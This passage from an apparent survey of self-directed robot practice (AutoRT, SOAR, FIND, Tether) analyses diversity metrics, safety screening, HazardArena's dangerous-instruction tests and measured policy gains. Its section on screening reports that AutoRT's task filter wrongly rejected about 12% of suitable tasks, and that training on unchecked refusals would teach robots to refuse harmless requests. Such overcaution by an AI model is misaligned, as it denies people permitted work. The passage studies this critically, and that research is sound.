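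AutoRT's robots could drive away from a spoiled scene, which an arm bolted to a table cannot do. Ahn and colleagues also swapped the scattered objects daily, so damage to those objects could build up for only about a day. Driving away requires space, and swapping objects requires staff. When a robot drives away from a mess, the mess also remains for the people who use the room.

### Changes that no task reverses

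No opposite task can undo spilled coffee, a broken glass or a torn napkin, and most useful housework also goes in only one direction. Liang and colleagues tested Tether's method of moving the robot on 12 tasks, including wiping marks off a whiteboard and putting a coffee pod into a machine, but left these two out of the long unattended sessions. Once the robot has wiped the board, it has nothing to practise until someone draws on it again, and the soft pod crumbles if the gripper holds it a centimetre from the right spot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not extend to tasks whose end state does not lead to another useful task.

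The objects in the unattended table-top experiments were mostly blocks, toys, cloths and bowls, which survive being dropped, so the recovery counts are weak evidence of how well a robot would recover in a kitchen. AutoRT had much less protection from irreversible changes. It proposed gardening tasks, such as removing dead leaves, that no robot could undo. A model that is freer to invent tasks people would want done will propose more irreversible ones.

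Few task proposers account for the state in which an attempt might leave the scene. Tether's planner looks ahead, but only to find the steps that make its target task possible. The rules SOAR and FIND use to choose tasks do not include the resulting state. RADAR comes closest among these systems because it must produce a reverse plan for every task. It could reject a task with no credible reverse plan, such as pouring out a glass of water, though Wang and colleagues do not describe using the plan as a filter. IVE's verifier checks for stability, which might prevent a fall, but it would not identify a change as permanent.

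FIND's preference for weak tasks probably increases the need for recoveries. In the earlier example with success rates of 90%, 60% and 20%, a robot that chose at random would fail 43% of its attempts, and FIND's weights raise that to 62%. If recoveries rise in proportion to failures, the robot would need over 40% more of them. That may be worthwhile for practising the right things when someone is in the room, but overnight it shortens the practice. Fang and colleagues do not report recoveries for the version without the preference, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the system recorded which task preceded each recovery, the rule could leave the riskiest tasks for the daytime.

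### What a disordered scene does to the recordings

Some disorder improves the data. In Tether, objects drifted well beyond their positions in the human demonstrations, including to the area around a cabinet, and the successful recordings cover those new positions. PlayWorld's recordings contain a wider range of missed grasps, slips and collisions than human demonstrations do.

Disorder also makes the robot look less capable. In tests that started from scenes people had set up, Tether succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts at four tasks similar to those it later practised. During play, it succeeded in 55.8% of attempts across all six tasks. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the uncontrolled scenes, where the bowl sometimes lay tilted on its side. A system that chooses tasks by recent success would count this drop as a loss of skill.

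Training only on successes then removes many of the attempts that began with a disordered scene. Suppose the bowl is tilted at the start of 20% of attempts, and the robot succeeds 10% of the time with a tilted bowl and 70% of the time with an upright one. Tilted bowls would make up only about 3% of the successful recordings.

A stuck object narrows the data in a different way, because its tasks stop producing recordings while the others continue. This could partly explain why SOAR's ten scenes yielded such different amounts of data. According to *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, one scene produced 2,056 successful episodes, 44% of the total, and another, with a toy-sized mushroom and a blue bowl, produced 46. The scenes also differed in difficulty and number of tasks, and the published totals do not separate the effects of these factors.

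Resets also affect the data. RADAR repeats the same task from nearly the same arrangement for as long as its resets work, so many of its recordings start alike. A person who rescues a mug will probably stand it upright somewhere convenient, and after 30 rescues in six hours, much of FIND's practice may have begun from such arrangements. If a team saved the time since the last human reset with each episode, it could compare tidy and disordered starts and weight them accordingly in training.

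## Measuring task diversity and what screening costs it

Unattended robots can produce tens of thousands of recordings, but the total does not show whether the robots did many different tasks or repeated a few. Ahn and colleagues wanted useful data, but they thought the methods for training on such varied recordings were still too imperfect to measure usefulness fairly, so they judged AutoRT mainly by the diversity of its data. They measured diversity separately for the wording of the tasks and the appearance of the scenes.

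### Distance between instructions

To measure the diversity of the wording, they used Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. Every embedding has length 1, so the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical sentences and near 0 for unrelated ones. The diversity score is the average distance between instructions. The last column of the table gives the similarity that corresponds to each score.

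| Source of the instructions | Average distance | Equivalent similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Language Table, an earlier robot dataset | 0.988 | 0.51 |
| BC-Z, an earlier robot dataset | 1.070 | 0.43 |
| RT-1's dataset | 1.073 | 0.42 |
| AutoRT with PaLI describing the scenes | 1.100 | 0.40 |
| AutoRT with FlexCap describing the scenes | 1.137 | 0.35 |
| "Optimal" | 1.414 | 0 |

Ahn and colleagues call an average distance of √2 (about 1.414) between embeddings optimal. Two embeddings that point in opposite directions are 2 apart, but a large set cannot have every pair opposite, and its average distance cannot rise noticeably above √2.

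AutoRT scored higher than all three hand-written sets, but the gaps are small. With PaLI it beat RT-1's instructions by 0.027, and replacing PaLI with FlexCap added another 0.037. FlexCap mentions colours more often, so some of that increase may come from adjectives. "Pick up the toy" and "pick up the blue and yellow object" count as different instructions even if both refer to the same toy and the arm moves identically.

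The average is also a poor measure of how many different tasks a set contains. Suppose a set of 100 instructions consists of four unrelated sentences, each repeated 25 times. Each instruction is at distance 0 from its 24 copies and √2 from the other 75, so the average is 75/99 × 1.414 = 1.07, the same as the score of RT-1's dataset. With five unrelated sentences repeated 20 times each, the average is 1.14, about the same as AutoRT's best score.

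Nonsensical tasks can also raise the diversity score, because an instruction like "open keyboard" is far from any sensible one. Ahn and colleagues limited this problem by scoring only tasks that had passed the filter, from 70 randomly chosen scenes. The sample tasks they print from this comparison came from the teleoperation prompt, so the scored tasks probably did too. The scripted program's instructions, by far the most common, all begin with "pick", so they would probably score lower.

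Rewording a task can change how the robot moves, and Yin and colleagues use it to get different movements from PlayWorld's VLA. But AutoRT's scripted program picks up an object the same way whatever the object is called.

### Distance from familiar pictures

Ahn and colleagues scored a scene's appearance using a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to turn the first and last images of an episode into an embedding. They used the k-means algorithm to group embeddings of robot episodes into 1,000 clusters, then scored each episode by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. A high score means the episode looks unlike those that formed the clusters.

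Ahn and colleagues compared 1,000 random successful episodes from each policy, or all of them for RT-2, which had only about 44. Data from all three AutoRT policies scored higher for diversity than RT-1's dataset, and AutoRT's teleoperated data scored highest. Even the program with a single picking motion scored higher than RT-1's dataset, which consists entirely of teleoperated demonstrations of many skills. Ahn and colleagues attribute AutoRT's advantage to its more varied environments, which suggests that the score mostly reflects where the robot was.

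The score uses only the first and last pictures, so it cannot distinguish a robot that slides a cup across a table from one that lifts it. It also measures distance from old data, not variety within the new data. If the robot recorded the same odd scene 1,000 times, all 1,000 episodes would score high unless the team recomputed the clusters. Ahn and colleagues plotted the arm's paths and found teleoperated movement far more varied than scripted movement, but did not quantify the difference.

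Yin and colleagues use almost the same calculation to sort PlayWorld's practice recordings for the training order described earlier. They measure how far each moment of practice is from cluster centres taken from successful human demonstrations, and a large distance suggests a rare or less relevant movement. Their embedding combines four pictures from a one-second window, so it captures some of the movement that AutoRT's score leaves out.

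### What supervisors did to raise the score

AutoRT's robots spoke this visual score aloud in the pilot mentioned earlier, and supervisors responded by arranging crooked tables and putting objects on chairs. Ahn and colleagues show photographs of the results but do not report how much the score rose or whether anything fell.

Turning a table changes much of the image, while a new task with the same cup changes only a small part of it. A supervisor can therefore raise the diversity score more by moving furniture than by giving the robot a new task.

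The new arrangements also change the hazards without changing the words that AutoRT's filter checks. The instruction "Pick up the bottle" is the same whether the bottle is in the middle of a table or on the edge of a chair, so the supervisor has to catch this hazard. In the pilot, the supervisor was also trying to create unusual scenes.

Some odd arrangements are worth recording because people leave bottles on chairs. A team could keep most of the benefit by using soft or unbreakable objects in precarious places and having each scene checked by someone who is not trying to raise the score.

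### Counting scenes, verbs and movements

Lee and colleagues measure variety by the arrangements of objects that a robot reaches. Besides counting different arrangements, they calculate the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of visits that went to each arrangement. Entropy rewards an even spread. A robot that visits four arrangements 25 times each has an entropy of 1.39. One that visits ten arrangements, but spends 91 of its 100 visits on one of them, has an entropy of only 0.50.

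IVE's entropy was 4.1 to 7.8 times that of reinforcement-learning programs that explored by seeking unfamiliar images. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of arrangements, so these ratios do not mean that IVE reached four to eight times as many. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common arrangements that would have the same entropy. If a baseline had an entropy of 0.5, equivalent to 1.6 arrangements, an entropy 4.1 times as high would be equivalent to 7.8 arrangements.

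Two further measures take the robot's actions into account. Information gain gives less credit each time the robot repeats an action in the same arrangement, and empowerment measures how much the robot's choice of action determines what happens next. To make the comparison fairer, Lee and colleagues scored IVE using scene graphs separate from its own, which they built from the objects' true positions in simulation and from a different image-processing pipeline on the real arm.

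A simple way to measure task diversity is to count verbs, objects or places. In DROID, a robot dataset collected by teleoperation in 52 buildings, many verbs have fewer than ten demonstrations, and some have only one. *EgoDex* (2025), a dataset of videos of people using their hands, has more than 1,000 demonstrations for most of its verbs. But the paper acknowledges that verbs do not capture the full variety of movement. People open a drawer, a jar and an envelope with different motions, while "move" and "put" often describe the same one.

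Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, define diversity as coverage of tasks, objects, scenes, viewpoints, instructions, behaviours and outcomes, among other things. To compare movements across datasets, they plot where the hand or gripper grasps and touches things when objects start in similar positions. They list assessing diversity as one of the field's open problems.

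Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) propose a more complete measure of movement in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, and note that robotics has no widely accepted measure of diversity. They treat a demonstration as a path through a space whose dimensions include image features, the robot's position and its actions. A mathematical summary called the signature describes the path's shape but ignores its speed. They calculate a similarity for every pair of the n demonstrations, put the values in an n × n table K, and apply the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of K/n.

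Raising e to the power of this entropy gives an effective number of different demonstrations. It is 1 for 100 identical recordings, 100 for 100 completely different ones, and 4 for four different recordings repeated 25 times each. Applied to AutoRT's instruction embeddings, the same calculation would give 4 for four repeated sentences and 100 for 100 different ones, whereas the average distance gives 1.07 and 1.41. However, the result depends on the features used. When Sirigiri and colleagues recorded a drawer under five kinds of lighting, their method did not distinguish between the lighting conditions.

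### Whether higher scores mean better robots

Ahn and colleagues did not test whether their two scores predict how much a policy improves. Other teams have tested the effect of diversity, mostly with data that people collected, and the results depend on what varies.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, trained a robot model separately on three samples of equal size from a collection of more than a million recordings. One sample contained a tenth of the recordings of every task, another contained the tenth of tasks most relevant to the test, and the third contained a tenth of the settings. All three models then received the same further training on four tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich.

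The model trained on every task scored 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for the model trained only on relevant tasks and 0.33 for the one trained on data from few settings. Its score was highest even though fewer of its episodes contained the skills needed for the test, 59% against 71%. Each score averages 120 attempts, so its lead is more convincing than the 0.03 gap between the other two. Shi and colleagues conclude from further tests in changed surroundings that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills. If so, AutoRT's visual score may track a useful kind of variety even though it captures little about movement.

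In controlled tests for *EgoVerse* (2026), a dataset of first-person videos of people at work, adding scenes consistently reduced the error in predicting movements. Adding demonstrators helped more with folding clothes than with placing a cup on a saucer. The tests did not measure how often a robot would succeed.

Variety between demonstrators can also hurt performance. Shi and colleagues found that a model learns less well when people perform the same movement at different speeds, and that correcting for speed improved its performance by 15%. Sirigiri and colleagues' measure does not reward such differences because its signature ignores speed.

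Sirigiri and colleagues report correlations of 0.74 to 1.00 between the entropy of a dataset and the success of a policy trained on it, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But their datasets differed in size, and entropy rises as demonstrations are added, so part of the correlation may only show that more data helps. Their comparison of diverse and random selections of the same size is more informative. Diverse selections were consistently better on the easiest of three tasks from RoboMimic, a standard set of simulated tests. On the harder two, they were about the same as random selections, or slightly worse, when there were few demonstrations.

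Sirigiri and colleagues suspect that a small, highly varied selection contains too few examples of each movement to learn from. AutoRT's data also have too few examples of each movement. Sirigiri and colleagues tested only successful demonstrations and warn that a diverse selection could favour harmful recordings. A robot's failed attempts are often unusual, so a diversity score could rank them above its successes.

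In PlayWorld, practising with more kinds of objects improved the video model's predictions for objects it had not seen, and most of the gain came from the first third of the objects. But the model trained on human play, in which people moved the objects freely by teleoperation, was the worst at predicting how well policies would perform. Yin and colleagues suggest that variety may make these predictions worse when it is unlike anything a policy does.

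One of IVE's tests shows how a diversity score can rank policies in the wrong order. In a simulated scene with four objects, the policy trained on IVE's data matched goal pictures in 42% of attempts, compared with 33% for human data and 0% for both reinforcement-learning baselines. It also had the lowest entropy, at 1.53 compared with 1.90 to 1.96 for the others. That entropy seems to describe what the trained policies did without a goal, so it does not directly measure the diversity of the training data. The success rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests only 12 attempts per policy, and IVE's lead over human data would then be one attempt.

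### What AutoRT's screening removed

Screening rejects some suitable tasks along with the unsuitable ones. The counts from AutoRT's audit show how many.

| Proposed tasks | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| All | 214 | 45 | 259 |

The filter therefore rejected 28 of the 228 suitable tasks, or 12%. These made up 62% of its 45 rejections. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 17%, or somewhat outside that range because tasks from the same scene resemble one another. It is also unclear whether the rejections include tasks that the filter classified as suitable for a different policy from the one AutoRT had drawn. If they do, some of the 28 were not errors.

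This loss wastes almost no robot time, because AutoRT attempts only one task at a time and the filter left an average of 3.3 tasks per scene to choose from. But the mistaken rejections may have been concentrated among the most inventive tasks. The open teleoperation prompt produced at most about 100 of the 259 proposals, by the earlier estimate, and at least 14 of those were unsuitable. If all 28 mistaken rejections came from that prompt, the filter removed about a third of its suitable tasks.

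The test in scenes with knives, toy animals and people used only the open prompt, and its losses were of that size. With the constitution in the proposal prompt, the filter with the rules rejected 10 of the 35 safe tasks (29%), and the filter without them rejected 9. The table gives the losses for all three proposal prompts.

| Proposal prompt | Safe tasks proposed | Lost without rules in the filter | Lost with rules in the filter |
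|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 35 | 9 | 10 |
| No rules | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 57 | 15 | 11 |

The rules therefore caused little of the loss. In the first row, adding them lost one more safe task and caught eight more of the 15 unsafe ones. Across all three prompts, the filter with the rules lost fewer safe tasks than the filter without them. The example rejections still in the prompt of the filter without the rules may have led it to refuse harmless tasks that resembled them.

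The sample is too small to settle the matter. The measured loss was 29%, but the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 45%, and all the tasks came from five scenes. The refusal to cut a banana in Sermanet and colleagues' demonstration also suggests that a longer constitution might reduce diversity more than AutoRT's few short rules.

### Why lost tasks are not the same as lost diversity

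A filter that rejects 12% of tasks may remove almost no variety or nearly all of it. Suppose 88 of 100 proposed tasks are to pick something up, and the other 12 are each of a different kind, such as wiping, pouring or folding. A filter that rejects 12 tasks at random would leave about 11 or 12 of the 13 kinds, but one that rejects the 12 unusual tasks would leave only picking.

AutoRT's published scores cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, because Ahn and colleagues scored the proposals' wording only after filtering. Scoring the same proposals before and after would have needed no extra robot time. The average distance would suit this comparison poorly because it can rise when the filter removes near-duplicates and fall when the filter removes the only unusual task. The effective number of different tasks, or a count of the kinds of task that remain, would be easier to interpret.

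Correct rejections also reduce the variety of the data, and a count of mistaken rejections does not include this loss. Refusing every task with scissors is correct under AutoRT's rules, but the data then contain no cutting with scissors. Variety can also be lost before filtering, because the constitution in the proposal prompt may keep the language model from writing such tasks, and staff remove unsafe objects before the robot arrives. Neither of these earlier steps produces a list of what it excluded, as the filter does.

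Feasibility checks may reduce task diversity less than other screening does, because an impossible task rarely produces anything new. In IVE's test, removing the verifier seems to have slightly reduced variety, but no object on the table was off limits.

A team could reduce the task diversity lost to safety screening by asking the proposer for a replacement whenever the filter rejects a task, though a replacement restores variety only if it is similar to the rejected task. The output of AutoRT's filter often includes the rule behind a rejection, so the team could also count the rejections under each rule and have a person review a sample. If most of the mistaken rejections fell under the rule against two-armed tasks, for example, the team could reword that rule without weakening the rules against sharp objects.

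## Whether screened training data leave robots unprepared for hazards

Correctly screening out tasks with scissors also removes from the training data every example of how to behave around them. A robot that later works in a home will still come across scissors.

AutoRT's rules forbade tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical items, but did not forbid tasks near them. A recording from an office may well show the arm picking up a can next to a laptop. Ahn and colleagues also had staff clear away unsafe objects, so a knife would usually be gone before the robot arrived. A policy trained on these recordings may have many examples of reaching past electronics and none of reaching past a knife. If someone tells it to fetch a cup that is next to a knife, nothing in its training shows that the knife matters.

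The recordings also contain no refusals that a policy could imitate, because AutoRT's filter rejects tasks in text before any policy starts. Every episode pairs an instruction with an attempt to carry it out.

### The worry and the reply

The worry is that a policy trained by imitation behaves reliably in situations like those in its recordings, but homes and hospitals contain hazards that nobody has cleared away. The policy has also learned to attempt every instruction, because its recordings include no examples of stopping. If the gripper then knocks something over, the camera images become less familiar, and the policy has never practised recovering. On this view, clearing the table protects people near the robot during data collection but increases the risk to people near it later.

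The counterargument is that a robot trained on screened data can get its caution from other sources. A separate model can check instructions at deployment, as AutoRT's filter did during collection. A simulator can present fires and falling knives without risk, and people can demonstrate the few careful movements a robot needs. Recording dangerous tasks could also do harm, because imitation learning treats a recording of an arm pushing a fork into a socket as an example to copy. Reinforcement learning could penalize that act, but only after the robot had performed it.

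Both arguments tend to lump together three kinds of missing data: dangerous tasks, harmless tasks done near something dangerous, and failures followed by recoveries. AutoRT's rules deliberately remove dangerous tasks, and its staff incidentally remove many harmless tasks near hazards, but neither removes failures.

### Dangerous instructions

The most direct evidence on dangerous tasks comes from *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which takes its hazard categories partly from AutoRT. It pairs scenes that need the same movement but differ in whether that movement is safe, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. Chen, Gao and colleagues trained four VLAs on only the safe versions, then tested them on both. For all four, success on the dangerous versions rose along with success on the safe ones.

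They repeated the test on a real arm with π0, a widely used VLA, running 100 trials per condition. An operator stood by with an emergency stop, and a soft mannequin replaced the baby. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the task.

| Task family | Safe version, safe-only training | Dangerous version, safe-only training | Safe version, refusals added | Dangerous version, refusals added |
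|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Inserting into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaners | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discarding valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

The robot could therefore still do dangerous tasks that had been left out of its data. It learned the movement from the safe version and used it whenever an instruction required it. This is evidence against the idea that a robot stays harmless as long as it never practises harmful tasks.

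The last column supports the other part of the reply, because the remedy involved no dangerous practice. A program generated recordings in which the arm receives a dangerous instruction, begins to approach, and returns to a safe position before the critical moment. Chen and colleagues mixed equal numbers of these recordings and the safe demonstrations.

The near-perfect result probably overstates what the policy learned. Each family on the real arm had only one dangerous instruction, so a policy could do well just by recognising five commands. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mostly where the safe and dangerous versions looked and sounded alike, including in handing something to a baby.

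Counting only completed tasks also understates the danger, because a clumsy policy can do most of something harmful and fail at the end. Chen and colleagues therefore counted how often a policy reached the point just before the harm. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached that point in 61% of trials. With refusals in its training data, it completed 4% and reached that point in 6%.

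A separate check used a VLM to judge the instruction and the scene at the start and about every 20 steps afterwards. Averaged over the seven hazard categories, it caught 77% of dangerous cases and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the cases that damaged or discarded someone's property. Refusal training stopped the real arm from throwing valuables away, so a robot with both would have some protection where the check fails.

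AutoRT's filter could supply refusal examples with little extra work, by pairing each rejected instruction with the camera image and an arm that stays still. But most of the tasks the filter rejected in AutoRT's audit were suitable, so a policy trained on unchecked rejections would learn to refuse many harmless requests.

### Harmless tasks beside a hazard

If a knife lies beside the cup, the robot should still fetch the cup rather than refuse, but it needs a different movement to keep clear of the knife. Most tests of this skill use ordinary objects as obstacles and count collisions.

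*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of teaching or adding this caution in simulation. The starting model was π0.5, the successor to π0, trained on 100 demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 69% of attempts at three tasks without obstacles. The table averages results on the same three tasks with fixed and with moving obstacles.

| Version of π0.5 | Completed without collision | Collided |
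|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6% | 74% |
| Trained further on obstacle-avoidance demonstrations | 17% | 46% |
| With a safety layer (AEGIS) that corrects its movements | 24% | 29% |
| With a small added network trained in simulation (VLA-Stem) | 53% | 21% |

The fall from 69% to 6% fits well with the worry that screened training data leave robots unprepared for hazards, although obstacles also make the tasks harder for any policy. Adding the missing kind of data helped less than one would expect if the worry were right. Collision-free success rose from 3% to 48% when the robot had to stow objects around moving obstacles, but success fell from 17% to under 1% when it had to stack cubes near fixed obstacles, and there the collision rate hardly changed.

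*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, in which a VLM names the single most critical obstacle and depth cameras locate it. A program then surrounds the obstacle and the gripper with ellipsoids. If the VLA's next movement would make the two collide, the program changes the movement as little as possible to prevent it. A proof guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided the system has identified and measured it correctly, but the proof does not cover the rest of the arm. If a knife and a cup of hot coffee both stand beside the target, AEGIS guards against only one of them.

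*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out another limit of such layers, which can block a movement but cannot suggest a better route. The robot may therefore stop short of its goal whenever they intervene. That would explain why, in Zou and colleagues' tests, AEGIS prevented most collisions but the robot completed only a quarter of the tasks.

VLA-Stem treats the VLA's next few movements as a path and trains a small network to follow it, detouring or waiting when an obstacle is in the way. The network learns by reinforcement learning in simulated scenes that start empty and then gain fixed and moving obstacles. It reduced collisions on a real arm without real-world training, which supports the argument that simulation can fill the gap. However, the network needs the position and size of each obstacle, which a robot in a kitchen has to work out from its cameras.

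Reinforcement learning in simulation can also train the VLA itself to avoid danger. SafeVLA, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes it, maximises task reward while keeping several safety costs within fixed limits, and deliberately provokes unsafe behaviour in training so that the policy learns from it. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates which states the robot can still keep safe. The policy pursues its task within those states and learns to return to safety near their edge. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA's accumulated safety cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. Its safety scores come from a VLM, so it may miss hazards that the VLM misses.

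A policy's general ability also matters for safety. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, built 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware, and recorded whether the robot succeeded and whether it broke a safety limit. OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the four policies they compared in full, succeeded safely in 42% of attempts and broke a limit in 21%. ACT, the weakest, succeeded safely in 20% and broke a limit in 49%. Across the four, the policies that were better at the tasks were also safer.

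In *HazardArena*, by contrast, better policies did more harm. This may be because its instructions are themselves dangerous, and accuracy helps a policy carry them out. Most of Lyu and colleagues' scenarios instead combine a harmless instruction with a nearby hazard, so accurate movement is a large part of safety. If this explanation is right, a robot that practises only screened tasks would get better both at keeping clear of a hot stove and at obeying an order to put a phone on it. This is a guess, because the four policies differ in much besides practice.

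Editing existing recordings could supply some of the missing scenes. The image editing that Sermanet and colleagues used to build ASIMOV could add a knife beside the cup in an AutoRT recording. The recorded movement would still be a good example if it happened to pass clear of the knife. Otherwise, someone would have to supply a new movement.

### Failures and recoveries

AutoRT's rules do not remove failed attempts, and nearly four in five of its scripted picks failed. SOAR and Tether leave failures out by training only on successes. If a robot cannot recover from a dropped mug, its training data may therefore lack recoveries for reasons unrelated to safety screening.

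In FIND, the robot's table held nothing dangerous, yet a person had to rescue the robot 30 times, mostly after failures that left objects in arrangements the VLA's training data barely covered. Fang and colleagues conclude that FIND still depends on how well those data cover the states a robot must recover from.

Keeping the failures would solve only part of the problem, because a recording of a mug falling over doesn't show a policy how to pick it up again unless the recording continues through the recovery. *RESample* (2025) looks for the mistakes a policy is likely to make and adds recordings in which the robot makes a mistake and then recovers. Adding at most 20% more data raised success rates by up to 12 percentage points. *FailSafe* (2025) generates failures in a simulator, pairs each with a corrective movement, and checks that the correction works before using it for training.

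In *Recova* (2026), a person demonstrates the recovery when the robot gets stuck, and the recording trains a separate policy used only for recoveries. In FIND's run, this could have turned some of the 30 interventions into training data, though each demonstration would have taken longer than setting the mug upright by hand. It would not help where the arm can't make the correction, as with Tether's upside-down bowl.

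*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), which describes itself as the first benchmark devoted to recovery, reports that the subject is largely unexplored for VLAs. A recovery learned with harmless objects may also be wrong for dangerous ones. Reaching again for a slipped cube is sensible, but reaching again for a sliding knife may push it off the table towards someone's foot. A policy that has practised recoveries only on cleared tables could therefore be more dangerous around a knife than one that stops. None of these studies tests this possibility.

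### A comparison that could be run safely

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how the same robot behaves around hazards after training on screened versus unscreened data. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they varied only whether the data included refusals. Zou and colleagues added scenes with obstacles, but they ran their comparison in simulation.

A real test would not need real danger. A knife with its edge and point ground off looks almost the same to a camera as a sharp one. An unplugged laptop can stand in for a live one, cold coffee for hot, and a mannequin's hand for a person's. One robot could then collect four datasets of equal size:

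- ordinary tasks on cleared tables, as in AutoRT
- the same tasks with the stand-ins left near the target
- ordinary tasks on cleared tables, with some episodes replaced by refusals of dangerous instructions
- ordinary tasks on cleared tables, with some replaced by failures and recoveries

The team would train a copy of the same VLA on each dataset, then test every copy in new rooms with differently shaped stand-ins. The tests would include harmless tasks beside a hazard, dangerous instructions, and scenes that had already gone wrong. People who did not know which dataset a copy had trained on would record any contact with a stand-in and how far the robot got with each dangerous instruction, because counting only completed tasks would not reveal near misses.

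Detecting a decrease in the contact rate from 20% to 10% would take about 200 attempts per copy. The team would also need to train several copies on each dataset, because copies trained on the same recordings can differ by chance.

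## How much robots improve from tasks they chose themselves

Five of the systems described so far used their robots' practice data to improve a policy and then tested it on a real robot. Reported success rates rose for all five, but one system gained three extra successes in 24 attempts while another reached near-perfect performance. The amount of testing also varied widely. In three of the five, people wrote the list of tasks the robot practised, so a gain does not by itself show that a model chose good tasks.

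### AutoRT's three extra successes

Ahn and colleagues collected data for variety and ran only a "sanity check" of whether it helps training. They fine-tuned RT-1, the earlier Google model, on an equal mix of its original data and AutoRT's. They chose RT-1 over RT-2 because it trains faster and costs less to train.

The tests covered two skills that RT-1 performs poorly. One was picking up objects at three heights (a desk, a shorter table and the floor), with four instructions per height. The other was wiping a table with a sponge or a cloth, with five instructions. The robot attempted every instruction twice.

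| Training data | Picking at different heights | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1's original data | 0 of 24 | 1 of 10 |
| Original data and all AutoRT data | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 of 10 |
| Original data and AutoRT's teleoperated data | 0 of 24 | 2 of 10 |

Three successes against none is weak evidence that the extra training helped. If the training had made no difference and three of the 48 picking attempts happened to succeed, all three would come from the same model about 23% of the time, so a two-sided exact test gives p ≈ 0.23. The retrained model would have needed five successes in 24 to get just below the usual 5% threshold. For wiping, p is about 0.58. Pooling the two abilities gives 6 of 34 against 1 of 34, with p ≈ 0.11. These p-values overstate the evidence, because the test treats two attempts at the same instruction as independent.

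Ahn and colleagues also conclude that the data robots collected without a person steering them can be useful, since the model trained only on the teleoperated data could not pick at different heights. This again compares three successes with none, but the conclusion is plausible because the scripted program recorded thousands of successful picks in real buildings, while the language model's prompt for teleoperation included an instruction to avoid simple picking.

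The AutoRT paper describes the increases as modest and notes that the system was not built for high success rates. The test does not rule out a useful gain, since a policy that succeeds in 3 of 24 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

### SOAR's doubled success rate

SOAR's evidence is much stronger. Five robot arms practised for about 120 robot-hours in ten scenes. For each scene, the team trained a policy on the original training data plus that scene's practice data, and tested it on two to four skills there. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* reports that the average success rate rose from 28% to 57%, and that the policy improved in all ten scenes. If practice had no effect and each scene were equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all ten improving would be about 1 in 1,000.

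Each scene supplied few practice recordings compared with the original dataset, so the team sampled them ten times as often in training as their share of the data would imply. The robots had also moved more slowly on their own than under human control, because the policy averages over several possible movements. The team corrected for this by adding each pair of consecutive movements together. Part of the gain may come from this correction, since a faster arm is more likely to finish within the time limit.

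The team also trained one policy on the data from all ten scenes and tested it on six tasks in three of them. The table combines the results for the two tasks in each scene.

| Scene | Practice episodes judged successful | Before practice | Trained on this scene's data | Trained on all scenes' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green block and bowl | 2,056 | 30% | 75% | 65% |
| Carrot and plate | 700 | 40% | 65% | 65% |
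| Spoon and plate | 200 | 30% | 35% | 65% |
| Average | | 33% | 58% | 65% |

All the published success rates for single tasks are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each task was attempted ten times and each average covers 60 attempts. If so, the rise from 33% to 58% is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), but the further rise to 65% is only four more successes.

Training on a scene's own data helped most in the scene with the most data. The spoon scene, with 200 episodes, hardly improved until the team added data from elsewhere. That improvement, from 7 successes in 20 to 13, could still be luck (p ≈ 0.11). The added data also included 700 episodes from the carrot scene, where the robot moved things on and off a blue plate as it did with the spoon.

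RoboFuME and DIAL scored zero on the two block tasks, on which SOAR scored 80% and 70%. Both methods normally use human demonstrations, RoboFuME to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning and DIAL as data to which a VLM adds instructions. SOAR gave both methods its own practice data instead. RoboFuME's policy could not pick up objects even after its initial training. Since SOAR's policy scored 40% and 20% on these tasks before any practice, the zeros mostly indicate that the other two methods did not work in this set-up. They don't show whether SOAR practised the right tasks.

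### FIND's smaller but better-tested gain

Fang and colleagues started from a stronger policy. They trained the VLA π0.5 on 400 demonstrations, 50 for each of the eight tasks, after which it succeeded in 55% of attempts. After practice, it succeeded in 71.9%, so failures fell by more than a third.

This result has been tested the most. Fang and colleagues repeated the whole practice process five times. In each run, people scored 20 attempts per task at every checkpoint, for a total of 800 at the final checkpoint. Even if the starting figure of 55% came from a single round of 160 attempts, the 17-point gain would be about four times its standard error.

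The cause of the gain is less certain. The small correcting network learned from both new practice and the 400 old demonstrations, so some of the improvement might have come from reinforcement learning on the demonstrations alone. Fang and colleagues tested versions without the preference for weak tasks and without the check on corrections, but not a version without new practice.

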